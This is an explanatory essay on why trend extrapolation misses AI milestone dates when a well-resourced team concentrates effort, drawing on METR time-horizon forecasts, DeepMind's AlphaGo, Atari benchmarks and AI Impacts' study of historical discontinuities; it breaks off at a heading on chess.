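# How concentrated effort breaks trend extrapolation in forecasts of AI milestones

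## What a trend line assumes about effort

An AI milestone is a specified achievement with a test for whether a system has reached it, such as beating a champion at the board game Go or completing half of a set of programming tasks that each take a skilled engineer a full day. Forecasters usually predict the date of a milestone by trend extrapolation. They collect past results on some measure, calculate how fast those results have improved, and project that rate forward until it reaches the level the milestone requires. This method has a fair record, but it can miss by years when a well-resourced team pursues one particular goal, as Google DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo.

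### From a line to a date

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon". This is the length of software task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains how she forecast in January 2026 what the time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, so the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra suspected that recent progress had been faster than the long-run rate and set her median at 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40.

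In February METR measured a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The estimate was noisy, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Cotra still raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold on the older trend.

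Cotra's error was useful because she had written down a starting point, a rate and a range, so anyone could see within weeks that the rate was the weak part. A hunch that AI will be "much better at coding by Christmas" has no such numbers to correct. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that forecasters can check separate trend lines, such as those for computing power, benchmark scores and task length, against one another.

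Extrapolation also tends to beat intuition. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) graded the AI predictions he had published a year before. His Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, was 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 he would have scored by answering 50% to every question. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extend a series of numbers, and worse where he had relied on a few optimistic experts or on a sense of which subfields were hot. One forecaster's results on about a dozen questions are weak evidence by themselves, but in an earlier essay Brundage had pointed to a wider literature in which formal models beat gut judgement.

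### The effort inside the rate

The slope of a trend line is a product of two quantities:

progress per year = progress per unit of effort × effort per year

Effort here means the people, money, computing power and data that go into improving a particular measure. A chart of scores against dates shows only the combined result of how much effort went in and how much each unit of effort achieved. Anyone who extends the line therefore assumes that effort will follow its past trend, or that a change in what each unit achieves will happen to offset any departure from that trend.

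One of Brundage's successful forecasts shows how easy it is to overlook the role of effort. Early in 2017 he forecast the best median score that a single learning system would reach across about fifty Atari video games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100% is a professional game tester. The 2016 record was about 150%. He extended the curve by eye and predicted, with 80% confidence, a score between 300% and 500% by the end of the year. A system named Ape-X then scored 434%, within his range, but it used far more computing power and game experience than earlier systems. The best 2017 result he knew of that used resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223%, well below his range. The trend continued because effort increased, but a forecaster who looked only at the scores would have credited the whole gain to better methods.

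AI as a whole has a similar history. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the computing power spent on the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. It estimates growth of roughly tenfold a year in "effective compute", the combined effect of better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms. Steady progress has thus come from exponentially growing inputs, and the trend lines would bend if that growth slowed.

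Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out by how much. In their model a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, and algorithms improve according to how much compute researchers spend on experiments. Both time horizon and compute had grown at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. From these premises they derive a simple rule:

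future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

One forecasting rule assumes that halving compute growth also halves horizon growth. OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute growth will slow from about 2028. Given those projections, a model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 under the rule, compared with 2029 on the plain trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The rule depends on the contestable premise that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress, and horizons have since grown faster than the rate used to calculate these dates. The method of plotting progress against effort, then separately forecasting effort over time, is still useful.

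It is defensible to assume that the inputs behind broad measures of AI capability will keep growing for a few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges exponential growth in compute, algorithms and data to be technically feasible until about 2030, with experts divided about what follows. The assumption has no such support for a narrow measure, because total computing power can quadruple every year while nobody applies any of it to a particular game or list of mathematical problems, and then one laboratory can decide to do so.

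Suppose a score is 50 points short of the goal and one team adds 5 points a year. Extrapolating that trend puts the goal ten years away. Now suppose a second team brings ten times the effort, but each unit of effort produces only half as much progress because the easy ideas run out and large teams duplicate work. The second team raises the score by 5 × 10 × ½ = 25 points a year and reaches the goal in two years. Efficiency would have to fall to a tenth of its old value before the larger team was no faster than the first.

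How far efficiency falls is an empirical question. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a slowdown agreement between AI developers, writes the same identity as research productivity times research capacity. It sets capacity equal to the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute doubles the pace. Under that assumption, tenfold effort multiplies the pace by about 3.2, and the 50 points take a little over three years instead of two, still far less than ten.

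The starting date matters more than the exact efficiency. If the large team begins *s* years from now, it reaches the goal 2 + 0.8*s* years from now, which is 2.8 years if it starts in one year and 6 years if it starts in five. The chance of success within three years is therefore the chance that the large team starts within the next fifteen months, and the past scores contain almost no information about that.

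A count of researchers also misses the effort contributed by AI systems. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November 2026 METR assessment of the AI company Anthropic. The assessment found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing part of the research.

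### Three ways to leave the line

Results can depart from a trend through a one-off jump, a lasting change in rate or a threshold effect, and each needs a different correction.

A one-off jump raises the level of a trend without changing its slope. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 is a clear example. It was around 400 years early relative to the growth of Royal Navy warships, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a long-running study of technological trends meant to help judge how abruptly AI might advance. Shipbuilders then took about forty years to build a larger ship. In the worked example, a jump of 20 points saves four years, but the remaining 30 points still take six years at the old pace.

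After a lasting increase in the rate of progress, a forecast that extends the old trend line falls further behind every year. The record temperature at which a material superconducts (carries current without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. AI Impacts found that it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year after the discovery of a new compound in 1987. The compound itself was a large jump, but a forecast that included the jump and then returned to the old rate would have been far too low for the years that followed.

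AI went through both kinds of change in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale and found that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They extended this trend to 2028 but called the forecast naive because it leaves out whatever drives the trend. Their own check supports the warning, since a line fitted to data through September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, though they chose that date as close to the worst possible one. When they let the slope change, the best-fitting break was in April 2024, with progress of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after.

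Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) revisited the question using later data and four measures. On three, reasoning models brought a one-off gain and then a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning puzzles that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but a break would have been hard to detect with only about a year of earlier data. The three that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which laboratories had deliberately targeted and where a computer can check the answers. One would expect this pattern if much of the acceleration followed effort.

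Whether a new rate lasts may also depend on effort. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because laboratories were raising the share of their compute used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from a low level, and that share could only rise so far. By November the slowdown had not come, and the doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported still amounts to about tenfold growth a year.

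A threshold effect makes gradual progress look like a jump on a chart. Until 1919, the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Aircraft had been gaining speed and range since 1903, but they didn't count toward the transatlantic record until one could fly the whole distance. When a modified bomber made the crossing at 106 knots, the record for carrying a military payload across the ocean moved 351 years ahead of its trend. A chart of ship speeds gave no warning of this jump, but a forecaster who also charted aircraft range could have anticipated it. Pass-or-fail milestones in AI can cause the same surprise, since a system that gets steadily further into a proof gets no credit until it finishes one.

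Concentrated effort can break a trend in several ways. A campaign that disbands after reaching its goal produces a one-time jump, while a team that keeps its budget may produce a new rate of progress. Spending on one lagging component can push a whole system past a threshold.

### Counting a discontinuity in years

Comparing surprises across ships, superconductors and chess programs requires a common unit, and points on a scale will not do. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI lacks even a scale of its own on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does on a thermometer. AI Impacts therefore counts in time. A discontinuity is a single advance well beyond what the past trend predicts, and its size is the number of years by which it came early:

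discontinuity = (gain since the last record ÷ past yearly rate) − years since the last record

In the group's worked example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those over 100 years large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only when the earlier trend was clear enough to make the new point surprising.

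According to the companion page, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers subtract the elapsed years when they measure a discontinuity, so a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of catching up counts as zero. After one surprise they keep the old rate, and they start a new, faster trend only after two in a row. They choose the shape of the curve by judgement, usually a straight line or an exponential, and this choice can affect the result more than anything else. The Great Eastern's discontinuity falls from 400 years to 11 or 13 if the trend in ship size was a hyperbola, which fits the warship data better.

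The group examined 38 trends and found a discontinuity of at least ten years in 20 of them, and a large, robust one in 12. It had picked trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities, so these shares are at best a loose upper limit for technology in general.

A low count of discontinuities is weaker evidence for trend extrapolation than it seems, because over the horizons that matter for AI, a forecast can fail badly without producing a discontinuity large enough to be counted. In the example of the 50 points, the large team makes ten years of progress in two. That discontinuity of eight years falls below the ten-year cutoff, yet the forecast was wrong by a factor of five. The ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 also contain no discontinuity above the cutoff, and neither does the image-recognition record around AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known contest in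 2012. Measuring discontinuities in years of earlier progress also makes them larger when that progress was slow. If the first team had added half a point a year, the same 50 points would equal a century of progress, and much of that figure would reflect how little effort had gone into the problem before.

### Replacing the plain line

A forecaster thus needs to know when the plain line misleads, by how much, and what to put in its place. The work goes in this order:

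1. Check the effort in the past trend. Find out who produced the results and with what people, money, computing power and data. A neglected measure, which few capable teams have tried hard to improve, leaves more room for a surprise than a contested one.
2. Judge whether a well-resourced team will commit to the goal, and express the answer as a commitment rate: the chance per year that one takes it on.
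3. Estimate what the commitment would buy, allowing for the lower return on each added unit of effort.
4. Combine the slow path and the fast path into a single probability for the date in question.
5. Read the result when it comes. A jump on a targeted measure is weak evidence about other measures, while a general speed-up, with faster progress across many capabilities at once, should move the forecasts for all of them.

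## Computer Go: the forecasts and the team that beat them

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Go has far more possible positions than chess. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo played the European champion Fan Hui in London and won all five formal games. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a head start before, and many specialists had expected it to take another ten years.

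### What forecasters had to go on

In Go, the weaker player gets a head start by placing handicap stones on the board before the game begins. These stones also serve as a measure of strength, because each amateur grade is worth roughly one stone. Amateur ranks rise through the kyu grades to 1 dan and then to about 7 dan. Professionals have separate dan ranks, which are closer together in strength.

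Diamond (2016), in *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, traces how the handicaps given to programs against strong human players shrank. In 1998, very strong players could beat programs after giving them 25 to 30 stones. The program MoGo beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap in 2008, and Zen needed only three stones in 2013. Without a handicap, programs still fell short of the best amateurs. In October 2015, the month of AlphaGo's match, Zen lost 3–1 to the German amateur Franz-Jozef Dickhut.

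Much of this progress came from Monte Carlo tree search, which Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explain in *Go-bot, go*. Chess programs look ahead through possible moves and score the positions they reach, but Go has too many moves to follow, and nobody had found a simple formula for who is ahead. With Monte Carlo tree search, the program plays out many games from the current position with random moves, counts how often each candidate move leads to a win, and spends more of its remaining time on the promising ones. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors had done little for Go programs for about six years before the method arrived in 2006. After that, Go programs played better when they had more computing power.

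In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Hearn used that link to estimate when computers would match professionals. One of MoGo's programmers had said that a version with twice the computation beat the old one 63% of the time. Hearn took this as half a stone, so a full stone required four times the computation, or about four years of hardware progress at the usual rate. MoGo's professional opponent thought eight stones would give a hard game, so parity would take 32 years and arrive around 2040. Hearn found this surprisingly long, since ten years seemed intuitively right to him, and guessed that better algorithms might take off a decade. The 32-year estimate accounted only for faster computers, not for any change in who was working on the problem.

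In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' playing strength and predicted superhuman Go in four years. Brundage, who collected several of these forecasts in a February 2016 post called *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, counts that as one year off. The forecast was much more accurate than most expert intuition, though luck may have helped. Programs' best rank on KGS, a popular Go server, rose more slowly after 2011, and Brundage thinks a recalculation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. If so, the forecast was accurate partly because of a burst of new effort that the trend did not reflect.

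The pessimists were well informed. Schaeffer and his co-authors, who had built a leading program, rated the best programs as strong amateurs in July 2014 and reported that progress had slowed. They expected programs to match the top humans eventually but gave no date. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that this would take another decade or more. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016), the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna said after the match that many experts had not expected AI to master the game within ten years.

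Nobody had surveyed experts systematically, however, and some had expected a faster result. Early in 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Alex Champandard recalled that game-AI experts at a gathering around the same time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or others could speed up progress. Brundage published both accounts after AlphaGo's win, so they deserve less weight than forecasts recorded beforehand. The second is still the most instructive forecast, because it makes the date depend on whether a large organisation would try.

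That idea was already several years old. Shriver (2007), in *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go*, shared an article by Feng-hsiung Hsu, a designer of IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, who planned a student project at Microsoft to test some ideas. If they worked, he wrote, "a full-scale project to dethrone the best human players" could follow. No machine from such a project appears in Diamond's history of the leading programs.

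### What DeepMind brought

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. A policy network picked out moves worth considering, and a value network estimated who was likely to win, using only the current position. DeepMind first trained the system on a large collection of human games from the KGS Go server, then had it improve by playing against itself.

DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people. Brundage took the lower figure from a remark by David Silver, one of the team's leaders, and the higher one from the author list of DeepMind's paper in *Nature*. One or two people built Facebook's rival program. Silver and his colleague Aja Huang already knew both Go and computer Go well. Programmers had been turning computer Go from a hobby into full-time work since about 1990, but a team of this size was new to the field. Brundage compared it with the teams behind Deep Blue and IBM's quiz-playing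 system Watson.

DeepMind also used far more hardware. Brundage looked up the machines behind other Go programs of the time and found none with more than about 36 CPUs. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, the graphics processors that run neural networks quickly. The version that played Fan Hui was somewhat smaller. The comparison below combines figures from Brundage, Diamond and computer-go.info with results from the *Nature* paper, and covers only the hardware each program used while playing.

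| Program | Hardware during play | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| MoGo, 2008 | 800-node supercomputer | 2 to 3 dan amateur |
| Crazy Stone | slightly under 48 CPUs, no GPUs | high amateur |
| Facebook's darkfmcts3 | 8 CPUs, up to 64 GPUs | 5 dan amateur on KGS |
| AlphaGo, smallest version tested | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | Elo about 2,200, slightly above Crazy Stone |
| AlphaGo, main single-machine version | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | lost 1 of about 500 games against other programs |
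| AlphaGo, version that played Fan Hui | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | low professional |
| AlphaGo, largest version tested | 1,920 CPUs, 280 GPUs | Elo well over 3,000 |

### How strength varied with hardware

Elo ratings turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected share of wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

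A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win 76% of their games, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to win 99%. Only the differences between ratings matter, so a rating has meaning only relative to the pool of opponents it was calculated from.

DeepMind ran AlphaGo on different machines, allowing two seconds per move. Its Elo rating ranged from about 2,200 on the weakest hardware to well over 3,000 on the strongest. That difference, due entirely to hardware, is the gap between an amateur and a professional. On the weakest hardware, AlphaGo was only a little better than Crazy Stone and Zen. Brundage suspected that this version was no better than the newest Zen, which had also begun to use neural networks and briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016.

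The huge cluster accounts for less of this range than its size suggests. According to the *Nature* paper, the version spread over many machines won 77% of its games against the version on one machine. By the formula above, that is about 210 points, or roughly one handicap stone. Most of the range of 800 points or more is therefore the gap between the single-machine versions with one GPU and with eight, and a small team could have bought eight GPUs.

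### Brundage's adjustment

In February 2016, Brundage argued that observers had compared the best result a few people could get from a few dozen processors to the best result more than a dozen leading researchers could get from a cluster. He proposed that forecasters track the state of the art separately at several levels of resources, and adjust any impressive result for hardware, data and effort before reading it as a sign of faster progress.

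He could support only the hardware adjustment with numbers, which came from DeepMind's own scaling study. He expected AlphaGo to improve on earlier programs at equal hardware, but by much less than the headline comparison implied. He did not know what data earlier programs had trained on, and thought the KGS games might have contributed a good deal. He also argued that if one expects a large team of very capable specialists to make progress on a problem, their success is less surprising than the same success by two people or by an existing general-purpose system applied to Go.

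After these adjustments, he thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the trend in reported performance, but he was unsure whether it had deviated from the adjusted trend at all. He said he was unsure because hardly anyone was modelling how progress depends on resources, so there was no adjusted trend to compare it with.

Brundage did try a little of this modelling. He extended the relation between GPUs and Elo to the longer thinking time of AlphaGo's next match, against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. This predicted a rating of about 3,500, close to Lee's, and Brundage thought AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. AlphaGo beat Lee that March. The result is only a partial test of the method, because DeepMind had spent the months between the matches improving the program as well as planning for longer games.

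### The case for a real jump

Some of the evidence points to better algorithms. Brundage himself pointed out a result that other commentators had missed, which was that AlphaGo's networks without tree search played at least as well as the best existing programs that used it. Hardware also doesn't easily explain why Facebook's program, which could use 64 GPUs, was much weaker than AlphaGo with eight. That comparison is imperfect because Facebook used fewer CPUs, and its program went offline after AlphaGo's win, before anyone could compare the two on equal machines.

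In 2008, MoGo beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap while running on an 800-node supercomputer. The same year, Crazy Stone beat a 4-dan professional with an eight-stone handicap while running on an eight-core personal computer. Single games against different opponents are weak evidence, but they suggest that the old methods gained only modestly from very large machines. If so, running Zen or Crazy Stone on a Google-sized cluster in 2015 would not have made either program as strong as AlphaGo.

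Experts at the time also saw something new in the method. Bart Selman, an AI researcher whom Conn interviewed, called AlphaGo the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search, and judged it a bigger advance in technique than Deep Blue. A programmer who replied to Huang's announcement on a computer Go mailing list praised both the idea of the value network and the "surprising power of the cloud".

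The strongest evidence came in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself. DeepMind (2017) reported that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Brundage had written that nobody could know how much AlphaGo depended on human games until DeepMind tried training without them, and the program trained without them was far stronger. This largely removes the need to adjust for data. The adjustment for the hardware used in play also shrinks, because AlphaGo Zero played on four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, where the Lee version had used 48. But the computation had shifted from play to training, where AlphaGo Zero stands at the top end of the 300,000-fold growth in compute since AlexNet that OpenAI charted.

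Effort and algorithms are also hard to separate as explanations, because new algorithms are a large part of what a research team produces. Someone who had known in 2014 that 15 to 20 specialists would work on Go with Google's money could reasonably have expected useful ideas from them, but not known that one would be as good as the value network.

### How many years early?

In a 2021 discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried to estimate the size of the jump. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) to estimate the earlier trend at about one stone a year from 1980. That trend already included better software as well as faster machines, since Grace found that in many fields algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware.

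Christiano estimated that the best programs played at 4 to 5 dan amateur level in 2012, and that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was 4 to 5 stones stronger. By AI Impacts' method, that is a discontinuity of at most one year. Christiano attributed one stone of the improvement to extra computing power during play, and without that stone AlphaGo was no better than the trend.

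Christiano put DeepMind's best system of 2017 about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 programs. The past rate was about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more because games between versions of one program exaggerate rating gaps, which left seven to nine years. His final guess, all things considered, was about ten years.

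Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI may advance in sudden leaps, distrusted the measurement. He suspected that someone had chosen stones in hindsight to make the curve look smooth, and he thought going from 5-dan amateur to the level of a top professional in four years was an enormous leap. He also doubted that the 2012 programs deserved their rank. Christiano replied that the graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, and that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points. The answer still ranges from roughly zero to about eleven years, depending mainly on whether one measures to the first AlphaGo or to the system DeepMind had two years later. The first AlphaGo is the right choice for the milestone of beating a professional, while the later system better shows how fast a committed team can go once it has a working method.

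### What the case leaves open

Nobody knows when a program would have beaten a top professional if DeepMind had not worked on Go. Zen and Facebook's program both improved quickly in the months before the announcement, with Facebook's gaining two or three grades. By November 2016 the professional Michael Redmond thought Zen had reached professional level, according to American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI* (2016). A match list on computer-go.info shows Zen and another program, CGI, each beating a 9-dan professional 2–0 without a handicap in July 2017. By then the rivals had DeepMind's paper to learn from and Zen had gained a corporate sponsor, so these results may not show that DeepMind brought the milestone forward by only a year or two.

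The resources needed to reach the milestone have also kept falling. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), the AI researcher Eric Jang says that a few thousand dollars of rented computing now buys what once took DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars. A small team would eventually have reached the milestone, but AlphaGo's history doesn't show when.

Most outsiders could not have used the adjustment in time either. Toby Manning, the British Go official who refereed the Fan Hui match, had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before DeepMind would tell him what the job was. Articles published in November 2015 indicated that Google and Facebook were both working on Go, but AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui by then. Earlier that year, a forecaster could have seen how little effort had gone into the existing programs, but would have had to guess whether anyone was about to add more.

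## Checking how much effort the past trend contains

A forecaster can check how hard anyone has tried to improve performance on almost any measure before asking who might commit to improving it. Past effort is often visible in the published record, but outsiders can rarely tell what a laboratory will attempt next.

### The check in three steps

A forecaster can start with the results that set records, because they define the trend. For each one, the forecaster can list who produced it, how many people worked on it and for how long, what they spent, what data they had, and how much computing power they used to train and run the system. Papers usually describe the hardware and data, and the author list gives a rough head count. Spending is harder to find, and the forecaster may have to guess.

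The next step is to plot the best score anyone reached each year within a fixed computing budget beside the raw record. The budget should be one that early results used, such as one graphics processor for ten days. The gap between the two lines is progress that came with added resources. The same data can also show how the budget needed to reach a fixed score changes over time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) defines software progress this way, as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, thanks to better algorithms or data. Neither version adjusts for the number of researchers. If a laboratory triples its staff and they find better algorithms, the fixed-budget line rises too, so the number of researchers needs its own chart.

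Finally, decide whether the measure is neglected or contested. A simple ratio helps:

headroom = largest effort a capable team could bring ÷ effort behind the current record

In early 2015, one or two people wrote a typical Go program and DeepMind was able to assign 15 to 20, so the headroom in people was roughly a factor of ten. A measure is contested if this ratio is near one and several serious teams have competed for years, and neglected if the ratio is ten or more and there are few teams. These cut-offs are uncalibrated rules of thumb. A test's fame is a poor substitute for the ratio, because a test can appear in every laboratory's announcements while hardly anyone works on improving the score.

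### Atari: a correct forecast that hid its inputs

Brundage's forecasts for Atari games show what the second step adds. In April 2016 he drew a straight line and an exponential curve through past median scores, and in May he predicted a score of about 190 to 250% by the end of the year. One new result was near the bottom of that range and another was near the top. But his later review put the 2016 record at about 250% for systems whose settings researchers had tuned separately for each game, and at about 150% without such tuning.

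In January 2017 he extended the curves again. Besides his main range of 300 to 500%, he gave 60% to a score between 400 and 500%, because the latest points looked exponential. Ape-X then reached 434%, so both forecasts came true. In the paper that introduced the system, Horgan, Quan and colleagues (2018), in *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay*, listed the resources behind the competing scores as well as the scores themselves:

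| System | Hardware per game | Game frames used | Training time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1 GPU | 200 million | 9.5 days | 79% |
| Gorila | more than 100 CPUs | not reported | about 4 days | 96% (49 games) |
| C51 | 1 GPU | 200 million | 10 days | 178% |
| Rainbow | 1 GPU | 200 million | 10 days | 223% |
| Ape-X | 376 processor cores, 1 GPU | 22,800 million | 5 days | 434% |

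Ape-X learned from 114 times as many frames as Rainbow, in half the time. The raw score rose by 284 points in a year, from the 2016 record of about 150%. At comparable resources, it rose by 73 points, to Rainbow's 223%, or about a quarter as much. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped Brundage grade the forecasts, thought the forecasts would all have failed if the comparison had been made at equal compute. He said the raw comparison was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers".

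The other three quarters came partly from hardware and partly from Ape-X's better way of using many machines. Hundreds of copies of the program played the game and sent their experiences to a single learner, which trained on the most surprising ones first. Gorila had also used more than a hundred processors, but with an older learning method, and scored only 96%. On six games, Horgan and colleagues raised the number of copies from 8 to 256 without changing the number of learning updates, and scores kept improving.

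They also remarked that most research at the time tried to get better results from a single machine, and that few had explored how to use more. Many researchers were therefore working on Atari with one GPU, but relatively few with several hundred processors. A forecaster who counted only the groups publishing Atari scores would have missed this difference, so it helps to estimate headroom separately for people, computing power and data.

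The records needed for such a check can be poor. For another forecast, Brundage needed to know how much data A3C, a 2016 system, had used. Bellemare first assumed 320 million frames but could not find that number in the paper. He settled on about a billion after matching a learning curve in one paper to an average score reported in another. An error of that size would greatly shift a point on an equal-resources chart.

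Effort can also be too small to keep a trend going. Brundage gave a 60% chance that programs would beat people on most speech-recognition benchmarks by the end of 2017, but this did not happen. He suspected that a bigger push on data might have been enough, though he admitted that he knew this field less well. He had not seen training sets grow much beyond the about 20,000 hours of transcribed speech typical of 2016.

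### Where jumps have occurred

If neglect leaves room for surprises, measures that few people tried to improve should have jumped more often in the past. The AI Impacts study of 38 technology trends is the widest collection of cases for checking this. Its researchers first looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and a public bounty for suggestions. They then chose related measures for each invention, preferring those with good historical data.

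They counted 88 jumps of at least ten years but judged only 20 of them robust, meaning clearly out of line with the earlier trend. Ten events, among them the first Egyptian pyramid and the first nuclear weapons, each produced a robust jump of more than a century. Four of the ten were new ways of sending people, messages or weapons across the Atlantic.

On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of one of these large robust jumps each year, or 1% a decade, but the jumps supplied 14% of an average trend's total progress. The yearly rate is useful for forecasting whether a record will jump in the next few years, while the share of progress matters more for forecasting how a trend will reach a distant level, since a few jumps may cover much of the distance.

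The researchers didn't record how much effort went into each trend, but one of their comparisons comes close to doing so. They separated "features", good qualities that most work on a technology does not aim for, from measures of how well the technology does its job. Ship size is a feature, because shipowners mostly want profitable voyages, while the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day is a measure of performance. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The six trends in product performance had two jumps among them, neither as large as a century of progress.

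We would expect that pattern if neglected measures jump more, but many of the jumps behind it are not independent. At least half of the 73 jumps in product features come from two trends in the size of Royal Navy ships and four overlapping trends in the height of structures. The 17 naval jumps disappear if ship size was growing hyperbolically.

The choice of cases adds another bias. The researchers went looking for jumps, so the frequencies they report are probably too high, although they could also have missed jumps in trends they followed only briefly. The selection may also distort the comparison between groups, because people propose ship size after hearing of a famous giant ship, but nobody proposes a measure of shipping profits that rose steadily for a century.

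Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change of rate, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record speed of aircraft went from gaining 16 miles per hour each year to gaining 129 after a British research aircraft set a new record in 1956. AI Impacts called the link between jumps and rate changes a quick observation in need of checking. Part of the link follows from the arithmetic. If a trend that gained one unit a year begins to gain 20, the first new record a year later counts as a jump of 19 years, even though only the rate changed.

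A forecaster who sees a jump should still expect more fast progress on the same measure to be more likely than before. How long that progress lasts depends on why the jump happened, and the study's largest cases had quite different causes.

### Spending, thresholds and new physics

The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, seems to have built it mainly because he thought it would be good. Its holds never filled, and it lost money for years before its owners sold it. Shipbuilders had no commercial reason to follow, so the jump in size did not change how fast ships grew.

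The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris in 1918, has a similar explanation. It fired shells to a height of 42 kilometres, 227 years ahead of the trend in altitude. It was a poor weapon because its payload was small, its barrel wore out quickly, and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The army used it to frighten Parisians. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone had a reason to build one.

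Checking the effort behind past records would have helped in both cases by showing that earlier record-holders were not trying to build the biggest ship possible or to send a shell as high as possible. But it could not have predicted Brunel's ambition or the German army's plans.

The first intercontinental ballistic missile, tested by the Soviet Union in 1957, raised the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic to about 10,000 knots, roughly 500 years ahead of trend. The jump was so large because a ballistic missile needs a minimum speed to cross at all. It flies without power for most of its path, so it must start fast enough to coast the rest of the way. Even the shortest Atlantic crossing takes about 7,000 knots, while the record-holding aircraft of 1945 flew at 288. The first rocket able to cross was therefore bound to beat the record by a wide margin, no matter how gradually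 rockets improved. The jump would have been visible in advance on a separate chart of rocket speeds, just as the 1919 flight would have been on a chart of aircraft range.

Nuclear weapons combined all of these causes. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, which put them some 7,000 years ahead of trend. The Manhattan Project, which built them, cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. But no budget could have produced the same result with chemical explosives. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and a chain reaction also requires a minimum mass of material. The size of the jump was therefore due to physics, though concentrated effort probably affected when it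 happened.

The check therefore works best where more people or machines could speed up a method that already makes some progress. It estimates how many times faster than the existing pace that progress could go. It is little help in forecasting a discovery that changes what is physically possible. Forecasting when a threshold will be crossed requires a separate chart of whatever is approaching it.

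### Chess as a contested measure

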